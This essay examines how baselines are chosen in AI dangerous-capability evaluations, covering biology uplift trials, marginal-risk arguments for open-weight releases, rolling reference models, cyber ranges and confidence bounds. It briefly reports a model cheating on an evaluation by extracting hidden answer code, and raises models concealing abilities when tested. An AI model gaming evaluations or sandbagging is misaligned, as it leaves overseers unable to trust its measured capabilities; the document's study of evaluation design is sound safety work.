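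The wording has misled others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the claim that the novices were 4.16 times more accurate, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists the figure as an accuracy uplift. The error is small here because accuracy without AI was low.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices without AI scored 5.1% on average, novices with AI scored 27.7% and expert virologists scored 22.2%. The 5.1% is only a few points above the score expected from tossing a coin for each statement, and is below the score of about 6.7% expected from a guesser who knows that two statements are true. The novices without AI evidently learned very little from searching for up to 90 minutes per question.

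The comparison with experts is less impressive than it looks. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues, so they too had only the internet. Novices with AI also scored higher than experts on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (41.3% to 31.0%), but lower on the molecular biology test (25.3% to 32.5%). All three novice results come from the group of ten, so they depend heavily on a few people.

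AI models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice what novices scored with AI. Many participants checked the models' answers against other sources, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. On a test like this, a novice can score much higher by copying correct answers without understanding them.

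### The task that came with its key paper

The advantage of AI disappeared on a long virology planning task. The control arm scored 58.2% and the AI arm 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone had received the published paper the task was based on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this changed the task from finding the relevant literature to interpreting it, and so removed much of the help that AI would have given.

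A comparison with a shorter coding task supports them. Participants with similar backgrounds did that task without such a paper, and the AI arm scored 77.8%, against 16.7% for the arm without AI. If people with technical training gained nothing from AI, the gap should have been small on both tasks.

But the two tasks differ in many other ways, and nobody did the virology task without the paper. The researchers also did not give the models the paper, so a model may have given advice from other sources that conflicted with it. Two of the four models tested alone refused most or all of the task's prompts, and people in the AI arm may have met similar refusals. Only about 15 people did the task. The control arm did better on some parts and the AI arm on another, so the overall result could easily be noise.

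The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for human participants. This affected three of the ten grading criteria for the last section, so they graded people on the other seven. Since the mistake affected both arms, it doesn't explain why the gap vanished, but it makes the comparison with models working alone unreliable.

To test the explanation properly, researchers would give the paper to a random half of each arm. If AI raised scores by 30 points among participants without the paper and by 5 among those with it, most of its benefit on that task would come from finding the right document.

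### Retrieval without generated answers

Another baseline, a retrieval-only arm, would test that possibility on many tasks at once. A program reads each task, searches a large collection of documents and returns the most relevant passages unchanged. It may use a neural network to rank the passages, but it can't summarise them, answer follow-up questions or generate any other text.

Suppose novices score 5% with ordinary web search, 12% with automatic retrieval and 17% with a language model. Seven of the 12 points gained would come from finding the right text, and the other five from what the model did with it. A safeguard that stops the model from explaining a dangerous document but still lets it supply the reference would block only those five points.

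None of the trials described here included a retrieval-only arm. The virology task comes closest, since the researchers in effect did perfect retrieval by hand. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, AI alone, and people with AI. Comparing these can show whether people add anything to the model's answers, but it can't separate the effect of finding information from the effect of explaining it.

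Some evidence suggests that retrieval would not account for most of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues asked participants in the AI arm which kind of help was most useful, 35% chose explanations of concepts and 25% chose finding information. One control participant on the pathogen test complained that the available material was far too complex to understand. A better paper might not have helped that person, though it could be enough for an engineer.

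Before recruiting anyone, evaluators could check how often the top ten passages from the search contain the answer. If they rarely do, a model that answers correctly is contributing more than that search could. If they usually do, it would be worth testing whether novices can recognise the answer and use it.

### Why the two studies disagree

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The main reason is probably that a novice can type a model's answer into a form, but no model in these trials could carry out the laboratory work for them. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, so the web without AI was a strong baseline for manual skills.

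The gap is also smaller than it looks from the headline figures, because 4.16 is an odds ratio and 1.42 is a risk ratio. As risk ratios, the estimates are about 3.6 (2.4 to 5.3) for the computer tasks and 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) for a typical laboratory task, and the two ranges just overlap.

The participants' skill with AI may have differed too. Some of Zhang and colleagues' novices had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them. Active Site gave everyone a four-hour course, but 40% of its AI arm never uploaded an image, even though images might have helped a model identify what was going wrong. However, people who used the models more did not do noticeably better at cell culture, so it isn't clear that heavier use would have changed the result.

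The studies also define success differently. Most of Zhang and colleagues' scores come from separate questions, so a participant who fails one can still get the next one right. Active Site's main outcome required success at three difficult tasks, so one persistent weakness was enough to fail. A model that is very good at most steps and poor at one could produce a large uplift on the first measure and none on the second. An attacker who had to do every step alone would be closer to the second case, but one who could hire someone for the difficult step might get as much uplift as on the first measure.

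### Small pilots and developers' own trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the Los Alamos pilot. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure, five with ChatGPT o1 and the internet and five with only the internet. On the first attempt, three people in the AI group and one in the control group finished. After a second attempt for those who had failed, the totals were four in the AI group and three in the control group. A laboratory test confirmed the product for three people in the AI group and two in the control group.

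If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap in AI's favour as large as the first one about 26% of the time. The specialists' help also makes it hard to say what either group could have done unaided. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the study as a trial run for the method and recommend future tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, which would leave room for uplift to show.

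The Active Site trial shows the risk in that advice, because a task that is too hard for the control group may also be too hard for the AI group. Small groups also make the risk ratio unreliable. If one novice in 15 can do a task with only the internet, a control group of ten will have no successes about half the time. A single success in the AI group would then give an infinite risk ratio. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats an infinite ratio as a sign that AI has created a new capability, but in a trial this small it could easily be luck.

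The best-known early trials, from 2024, were also inconclusive. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild, non-significant gain in accuracy from GPT-4. RAND compared 15 teams planning attacks with and without language models and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were (p = 0.64). Both trials used models much weaker than today's, so their results are of little use for judging current systems.

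Anthropic has run several uplift trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts, which found no significant uplift, and a 2025 laboratory trial with eight people, which found no evidence of uplift. Later trials with PhD-level biologists reportedly found more uplift. On a virology planning task, experts with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as a group with only the internet. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a 2026 trial with 33 participants, in which the average score was 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, on a scale where 1 is a perfect plan.

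The second result is a risk ratio of 1.73, but with a control score of 0.37, the ratio could not have exceeded 2.7. The gain of 27 percentage points is therefore more informative, and the low ratio doesn't mean that the newer model helped less than Opus 4.5.

Reflection tested its model Beam against a rival model, Kimi K3, instead of against the internet alone. Twenty novices planned a hypothetical biological attack, and graders checked the plans for 14 necessary elements. The difference between the two groups' scores was not statistically significant, and one outlier strongly affected the averages. Reflection says it can conclude only that neither model gives novices material uplift. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because both models might help a great deal and by about the same amount. Reflection would need to show that both groups' plans were too poor to be useful, or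 compare them with plans from people who had only the internet.

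## Older and rival models

A reference model is an older or rival AI model that serves as the baseline for a new one. Reflection, for example, used Kimi K3 as the reference model for Beam. The comparison is quick when the test needs no human participants, because evaluators can run both models in an afternoon. It also fits many developers' argument that a release is acceptable if it adds little to what anyone can already get.

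### The argument from marginal risk

The argument took its present form in a debate about open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked how much risk such models add beyond that from closed models and older technology such as the internet. They proposed that anyone warning of a misuse should identify the threat, establish what risks and defences exist without open models, give evidence of the added (marginal) risk, consider how hard it would be to defend against, and state their assumptions. Most earlier studies had covered only some of these steps, and they concluded that there was too little evidence to tell how large or small the marginal risk was.

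To justify a release, a developer needs all of these premises:

1. People who would misuse the new model can already get a comparable one.
2. They could still get it if the developer held back.
3. The new model helps them no more than the existing one does.
4. A second source of the same help adds little harm.
5. The decision should depend on the harm the release adds, not on the total.

A rival's model that runs on the rival's servers, behind safeguards and account checks, is much less available to an attacker than one whose weights anyone can download. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found in 2025 that open-weight models lagged the best models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months, and the gap has since narrowed. Publishing the weights of a model as good as the best closed one would therefore give attackers its capabilities sooner than they would otherwise get them. A company can also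 withdraw a hosted model or tighten its safeguards, which is no longer possible once thousands of people have copied the weights. The first two premises are therefore much more likely to hold when the reference model is open.

The fourth premise gets less attention. Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack with an existing model and 5% succeed. A new model has the same success rate but is cheaper and easier to run, so another 100 people a year try. Successes rise from 5 to 10 a year, even though the two models' scores are the same.

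The main dispute is about the fifth premise. If every developer counts only the risk it adds, two companies with equally dangerous models can each excuse a release by pointing to the other. The argument doesn't account for the total risk, which may already be too high. Its defenders reply that a company that withholds a redundant model prevents no harm and deprives legitimate users of something useful. That is a good reply for one company deciding on its own, but it doesn't work for a regulator, who can restrict all the companies at once.

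### What the frameworks compare with

Developers' safety frameworks rarely rely on only one kind of baseline. The companies revise them often, and the table uses the versions published in 2025.

| Document | Compares a new model with | Kind of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April) | Tools available in 2021, for biological and chemical weapons; its own researchers in 2024, for AI research | Fixed date |
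| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May) | Anthropic's last fully tested model, to decide when to repeat the full tests | Developer's earlier model |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September) | Historical rates of AI progress, for AI research | Fixed period |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February) | What people could do without the model; the top risk level requires that it "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Whatever else exists |
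| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (July) | A "safe reference model" | Chosen reference model |

Some thresholds involve no comparison, so what older models could do is irrelevant. For example, one way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capabilities is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's 2025 framework accounts for rival models through an exception, which allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's 2025 policy has a similar clause, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Both clauses apply the fifth premise, but only after another developer has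 acted.

Under the EU Code, a provider can skip some steps, such as outside evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than the reference model. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must all be equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, and the provider must have no other reason to expect more risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the full risk assessment. A model whose provider skipped steps hasn't had the full assessment, so it can't serve as the next reference, which limits a problem discussed below.

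### A release justified by comparison

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters, with three other open models: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b. Meta concluded that releasing CWM added no frontier risk beyond what the existing ecosystem posed. The report is dated May 2026, but Meta had released the weights in September 2025, when the three reference models were between one and five months old.

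The table shows accuracy, with 95% margins of error, on the three parts of WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Chem | WMDP-Cyber (subset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% ± 1.8 | 76.5% ± 4.2 | 70.5% ± 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% ± 2.0 | 65.9% ± 4.6 | 69.0% ± 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% ± 1.9 | 73.3% ± 4.3 | 61.4% ± 2.1 |
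| CWM | 78.1% ± 2.3 | 64.6% ± 4.5 | 63.6% ± 2.2 |

Meta describes CWM's results as "on par with or below" those of similar open models. This is true when CWM is compared with the best of the three comparison models on each test, but it scored higher than some of the others. On WMDP-Cyber, CWM scored slightly higher than gpt-oss-120b, though the difference was within the margin of error. On BioLP-Bench, which tests the ability to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, CWM scored 17.7%, above Llama 4 Maverick (15.9%) and clearly above Qwen3-Coder (12.5%), but well below gpt-oss-120b (25.0%).

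Using the best score among the three reference models on each test is reasonable, because an attacker can download all three. But no single model may match that combined set of scores, so a stricter check is to use the same reference model for every test. CWM passes that too, since gpt-oss-120b alone matches or beats it on every overall capability score that Meta tabulates except WMDP-Cyber. Another of the reference models, Llama 4 Maverick, is Meta's own. A company's earlier releases can therefore raise the limit its later ones have to stay under, although leaving Maverick out changes nothing here.

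So the comparison is decent evidence for the third premise, at least on these tests, but it doesn't show that CWM is harmless. On SecureBio's three tests of practical biology, CWM scored about the same as the human expert references, with 23.8% against 22% in virology, 31.2% against 31% on human pathogens and 32.7% against 33% in molecular biology. An evaluator who used experts as the baseline would have correctly reported that a small open model performed at expert level, while one who used gpt-oss-120b would have correctly reported that CWM was 15 to 17 points behind a model that was already available.

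Some of the cyber tests were too hard to separate the models. None of the four fully compromised any of ten practice machines, and each solved only one or two of twelve exploit-writing tasks. Equal scores of zero are weak evidence that the models are equally capable, because better tools might have helped one model more than another. Meta gave the agents only two basic tools and 15 minutes per attempt, and acknowledges that richer tooling might have improved their results.

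Meta also didn't retrain any of the models for harmful purposes, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption is weak for open weights, since a single expert could retrain a model and share the result. CWM, with 32 billion parameters, also needs less memory than the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, so more people could retrain and run it. If CWM responded unusually well to retraining, a comparison of the original models would not show it.

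### How a moving baseline hides change

Each reference model was once a new release. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b for harmful skills before publishing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues reported that the retrained model might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models but did not substantially advance the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss-120b. Weeks later, the model was part of the baseline for CWM.

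The biologist Daniel Pauly described the same process in fisheries in his 1995 essay *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He wrote that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and does the same, so nobody sees the whole decline and recovery targets end up far too low. Pauly mentioned a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got caught in his mackerel nets off Denmark, because there was no market for them. Pauly wanted scientists to treat such anecdotes as data because they preserve an older baseline.

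Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues later tested the idea by interviewing three generations of fishers around the Gulf of California. They reported in a 2005 paper that the oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species as the youngest.

The "boiling frog" worry that an interviewee raised with Paskov and colleagues is the same problem over months. It is worse in trials with people, because the participants change as well as the models. The interviewee said that if researchers repeat a study with the same group six months later, the participants will be more familiar with language models and perform differently.

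Suppose a safety policy requires a full assessment whenever a new model scores at least 10 points higher than the one before it on a hazard test. The company's first model scores 30%, and each release adds 8 points.

| Release | Score | Gain on previous release | Gain on first model | Gain on last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 30% | – | – | – |
| 1 | 38% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
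| 2 | 46% | 8 | **16** | **16** |
| 3 | 54% | 8 | **24** | 8 |
| 4 | 62% | 8 | **32** | **16** |
| 5 | 70% | 8 | **40** | 8 |

Bold marks a gain that triggers the assessment. With the rolling baseline, in the third column, five releases add 40 points without triggering it. This can happen without bad faith, though a developer who knew the limit could also split one large upgrade into several small ones.

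Two rivals can produce the same result. Suppose company A starts with a model at 30%, B releases one at 38%, A then releases one at 46%, and B follows with one at 54%. Each release is only 8 points above the other company's latest model. But each company improves on its own previous model by 16 points, so comparing each release with that model would have triggered an assessment.

Open models' scores on the text-only virology questions have risen in a similar way. Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) scored 27.3% and gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) scored 40.7% in Meta's tests, and Beam scored 52% in Reflection's tests in 2026. The two companies used different settings, so the size of the second gain is uncertain. Comparing each new model only with the latest open model before it would show a gain of 11 to 13 points each time, although the total gain is about 25 points.

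### Fixed, rolling and dual baselines

A fixed baseline catches the accumulation, but from release 2 onwards every model triggers the alarm, even one that adds nothing to its predecessor. Staff soon learn to expect the alarm, and it no longer distinguishes a routine update from a large advance. The baseline date is also arbitrary. OpenAI's 2021 baseline excludes nearly all help from modern chatbots, so it has the same drawback as Anthropic's 2023 baseline.

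A dual baseline reports the gain over both the previous model and the first one. Release 5 would appear as "8 points above the last model and 40 above the first", and a policy could set a separate limit on each gain. Averaging the two would obscure the difference between recent and total change.

The last column of the table shows a compromise in which the baseline moves only after a full assessment. Anthropic's 2025 policy worked roughly this way. The company repeated its comprehensive tests when a model had at least four times the effective computing power of the last one tested that way, or when six months of improvements in training and prompting had accumulated. In the example, small steps can add up to at most 16 points before someone investigates. The compromise works only if the full assessment examines what people could do with the model. The drift returns if assessors only ask whether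 the model is much more dangerous than the previous one.

A reference model also has to stay unchanged, which can be difficult to ensure. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who was preparing a cybersecurity study, found that nominally the same public model had begun to refuse many more requests. The researchers no longer had access to the earlier version. The proposed solution is for developers to keep frozen, clearly labelled versions and give researchers controlled access to them. If a model's weights are open, an evaluator can store a copy and run it on new tests years later. Trials with people are harder to rerun because a new comparison requires new participants.

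### How fast a reference model ages

METR measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the system completes half the time. The tasks are mostly software work. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The gap between a reference model and the current frontier is then

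growth = 2^(age in months ÷ 3.6)

| Age of reference model | How many times longer the frontier's tasks are |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 3.2 |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 10 |
| 18 months | 32 |

A frontier model from a year ago, used as a reference, would handle tasks about a tenth as long as today's best models can. If an evaluator in December 2026 used a leading model from mid-2025 as the reference, almost any new release would look like a dramatic advance.

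The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. For a doubling time of around 3.6 months, that would mean growth of 8 to 13 times a year. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This matters a great deal for an absolute threshold, such as "can do a week's work", but much less for comparing two models on the same tasks, because both horizons would move by about the same factor.

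Equal ratios don't mean equal progress, however. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are almost as easy for AI as those that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The table also doesn't apply directly to biology or cyberattacks, where the pace may differ.

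A reference model's score can also be uncertain. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR warned that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted these attempts. Counting them as failures lowers the score and makes the next model's improvement look larger, while counting them as successes does the opposite. An evaluator who uses such a model as a baseline should score it and the newer model by the same rule, and report the comparison under each rule.

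### Zero successes for the older model

GPT-5.6 Sol was also the older model in a 2026 cyber comparison. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the Zero Energy cyber range, a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted way in.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
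|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The often-quoted time of 5 hours and 18 minutes is from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

The conditions both helped and hindered the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than intended. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, that some standard Windows protections were off, and that the software lacked the latest updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which left less to navigate but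 also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) notes that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, before OpenAI had released it. The public model may therefore behave somewhat differently, even apart from its safeguards.

None of this undermines the main result that two general-purpose models can compromise a hardened network on their own. In AISI's view, that result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which doesn't require a reference model. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol adds information about the speed of progress, since Sol came out only in July.

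The size of the jump is harder to establish, because if one model fails every attempt and another succeeds every time, the ratio of their success rates is infinite. A small improvement on each step can produce such a result when a task has many steps. If an attack takes 30 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time and cannot retry, it completes the attack 4% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 74% of the time.

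When both models succeed some of the time, tests show a large but finite gap between them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any at the top level. On a separate set of longer attack scenarios, the average rose from 27% to 59%. Excluding the top level, Astra succeeded roughly two to four and a half times as often as Sol.

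AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, shows how partial credit changes the comparison between models on a single test. It simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, so the ratio of its success rate to any earlier model's is again infinite. With partial credit, the ratio to the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, is about 1.4, because Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16.

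### Equal prompts, tools and spending

AISI cautions that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens (the units of text a model processes) or different prompts. An older model's failure shows that it could not do the task with the effort the evaluators put in. If they spent weeks adapting the agent software to the new model, then ran the old one on that software without adjusting it, part of the gap in scores comes from their extra work on the new model.

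A limit on time or spending can by itself create or remove a gap between models. If AISI had stopped every Zero Energy run at 24 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would still have succeeded in more than half its runs, because its median time was 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 42.6 hours, would have failed in more than half, and the newer model would have appeared far more capable. Without that limit, both models succeeded every time and differed only in speed and cost.

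The models being compared should also get the same number of attempts. For The Last Ones, AISI averaged 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens for its newest models, but for some older ones it had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens and only 5 of up to 100 million. A model with a true success rate of 30% has a 17% chance of failing all 5 runs, compared with a 3% chance of failing all 10. With fewer runs of the older model, evaluators are more likely to miss an ability it has and then mistake that ability for a new one in the newer model.

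Which error matters most depends on the claim. A developer who wants to advertise progress benefits from a badly prompted reference model, while one who wants to show that a release adds little risk benefits from strong prompts for the rivals and weak ones for its own model. Meta guarded against the second problem by trying several prompts on CWM and reporting its highest scores. On one set of cyber challenges, gpt-oss-120b sometimes refused by describing an approach in general terms without carrying it out. This probably lowered its score and made CWM look riskier by comparison, which worked against Meta's conclusion.

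As in a comparison with a fuzzer, each model should usually get the same money and time, not the same number of tokens. The cost of a successful attack should include the failed attempts. If a model costs $5 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten, each success costs $50 on average, less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's median, provided the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked.

A headline result needs a second test with other models before anyone treats it as marginal risk. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones and reached a similar level overall. Once GPT-5.5 was available, Mythos Preview's result was no longer something only one company's model could achieve. But GPT-5.5 was also a leading closed model, so its result is little evidence of what cheap or open models can do.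 AISI has warned that the narrower gap it measured for open models doesn't predict whether they will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. As of early December 2026, AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy.

A reproduction with a cheaper model is fair only if that model starts with the same information. If a leading model searches a large program and finds a flaw, and an evaluator shows a small model only the few lines that contain it, the evaluator has already done the search. In the 2024 test of known flaws, GPT-4's successes fell from 13 to one without the descriptions of the flaws. The evaluator should also give the small model similar code without flaws, because a model that reports a flaw in all code will also report every real one.

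## Choosing baselines and checking that they work

Suppose a model scores 45% on a hazard test with four options per question, where chance is 25%. A system that sees only the options scores 40%, novices with a search engine average 30%, and specialists average 50%. A developer could truthfully report that the model did much better than chance, slightly better than a system that never read the questions, much better than novices, or worse than specialists. To choose fairly among these baselines, an evaluator has to start from the claim the test is meant to support rather than from the model's score.

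### From the claim to the baseline

The evaluator should first write down who or what is claimed to be capable of which task, compared with what, and when. The date is easy to leave out, but a short trial measures only how well users do with today's AI, not how well they would do after a few years of practice with a released model. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that people often conflate the two. The developer should also state whether it claims that a capability is present or absent. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) covers both kinds of claim, and ties claims of absence to a stated set of tests.

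The next step is to name the most plausible other mechanism that could produce the same result, so that the baseline can rule it out. For the 45% it may be clues in the wording, and for a trial with people it may be web search. Like a null model, the baseline should keep that mechanism and lack only the one the claim is about. Everything else should match, including the questions, grading, time, tools and number of attempts. If a full match is impossible, the evaluator can usually work out which side the mismatch favours.

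The evaluator should then fix the baseline before seeing any results. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which scores would indicate that a capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before or after the test. Sending the plan to an outside body, such as a government institute, makes the stated timing credible. The developer can still change its interpretation if it discloses the change.

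Finally, it helps to report more than one baseline. In the opening example, the chance level and the options-only score together show that clues in the options could account for most of the model's lead over guessing, which neither baseline shows alone.

| Claim | Baseline | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| The score is not luck | Chance level or majority baseline, adjusted for the number of tries | The guessing rule ignores an uneven answer key (false alarm) |
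| The score reflects the ability | Shortcut baseline, or a simple tool that does the same task | The baseline overlooks a clue (false alarm) or uses real knowledge (miss) |
| The AI system changes what people can do | Control arm with the tools a real attacker would have | The control arm lacks ordinary tools (false alarm) or secretly uses AI (miss) |
| The system adds to what is already available | Best available reference model, with equal effort and budget | The older model gets poor prompts (false alarm), or the baseline rises with each release (miss) |

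### Running the test on systems with known abilities

An evaluator can check a baseline by running the whole evaluation on a negative test system, which lacks the ability, and a positive one, which has it. Gotelli's tests on simulated species tables used the same logic. For a knowledge test, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models come close to such a pair. The best positive system is only just capable enough to be dangerous, because a test that detects a highly capable system may still miss a borderline one.

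Suppose an evaluator trains 80 small models, 40 with texts on the subject and 40 without. Specialists question each model at length to confirm that the training worked. The evaluator then runs the hazard test and raises an alarm whenever a model scores significantly above the baseline. These are invented results for three baselines:

| Baseline | False alarms among 40 models without the ability | Misses among 40 models with it |
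|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 22 (55%) | 0 (0%) |
| Options-only score | 3 (7.5%) | 4 (10%) |
| Specialists' average | 0 (0%) | 26 (65%) |

The chance level is too low here, because models that only pick up clues in the wording can beat it. Most of the capable models score below the specialists' average, so that baseline is too high. The options-only score is a reasonable compromise, but 40 models give only a rough estimate of its error rates. Three false alarms in 40 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%, and zero misses in 40 with a rate of up to about 7%.

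The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common the ability is. If 10 of the next 100 models have it, the options-only baseline will raise about 16 alarms, of which 9 will be correct. Only one of the other 84 models will have the ability. So a little more than half of the alarms will be correct, even though the test misclassifies only about 8% of models.

Small models may be poor stand-ins for the best ones. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* warns that a model may recognise a test and conceal what it can do. Including a positive system trained to hide its ability would show whether the evaluator's prompts can bring that ability out. SecureBio also proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", which are results from cheap tests that track those of trials with people. A model that clearly helped people in a trial could then serve as a positive system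 for the cheaper tests.

The answer format alone can make a test insensitive to differences between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares two versions of the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to choose a single answer. On the select-all version that SecureBio recommends, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. An evaluator who used o1 as the baseline for o3 would have found no progress with the first format and a gain of 9 percentage points with the second.

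In a trial with people, a third arm could receive help that is almost certain to work, such as a specialist on the phone. If that arm did no better than the control arm, the trial would probably have missed a benefit from AI as well. SecureBio warns that readers may read a result as "no risk" when they should read it as "this design can't see the risk". An extra arm is expensive, but a pilot study could include one.

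### Ruling out a dangerous difference

Finding no significant difference in a trial does not show that there is none. *Not Null Enough* (Bausman and Halina, 2018) describes this mistake, known as the "fallacy of acceptance". The ordinary test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that AI makes no difference. To rule out danger, researchers must instead check whether the data contradict the assumption that AI helps by at least a dangerous amount.

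They first set a limit, say a rise of 15 percentage points in the success rate. They then calculate an upper confidence bound, the largest difference that is still reasonably compatible with the data. With n people in each arm, a rough formula for the 95% bound is:

upper bound = (p₁ − p₀) + 1.645 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) ÷ n]

If the bound is below 15 points, the trial has ruled out a dangerous difference, with at most a 5% risk of error. A full equivalence test also checks that AI doesn't reduce success by more than some limit. It passes if a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits. Only the upper limit matters for a dangerous capability.

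The table shows three invented trials, with p-values from Fisher's exact test.

| Without AI | With AI | p-value | Upper bound | Rules out 15 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 (10%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 0.66 | 28 points | No |
| 40 of 400 (10%) | 48 of 400 (12%) | 0.43 | 6 points | Yes |
| 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 0.001 | 7 points | Yes |

The first two trials found "no significant difference", but only the second is reassuring. In the first, the success rate doubled, and the true rise could be as large as 28 points. With two successes in each arm, the bound would still have been about 16 points. More exact methods give slightly higher bounds for such small trials. In the third trial, AI clearly helped, but by less than the limit.

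The limit should be based on an analysis of the threat rather than on what the researchers are able to detect. If AI makes no difference and 10% of people succeed in each arm, a trial needs about 70 people per arm for a 90% chance of ruling out a rise of 15 percentage points, and about 620 per arm to rule out 5 points. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, or 55 per arm if split equally. With 10% success in both arms, a trial of that size would put an upper bound of about 9 points on the rise. The Active Site trial's interval likewise excluded a risk ratio of 2.8 but not a doubling.

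A similar calculation applies when a model fails every attempt. After n independent failures, the upper bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large. Ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, and it takes about 300 to lower the bound to 1%. These bounds cover only chance variation. If the evaluators used poor prompts or the control arm secretly used AI, the real danger could exceed the bound.

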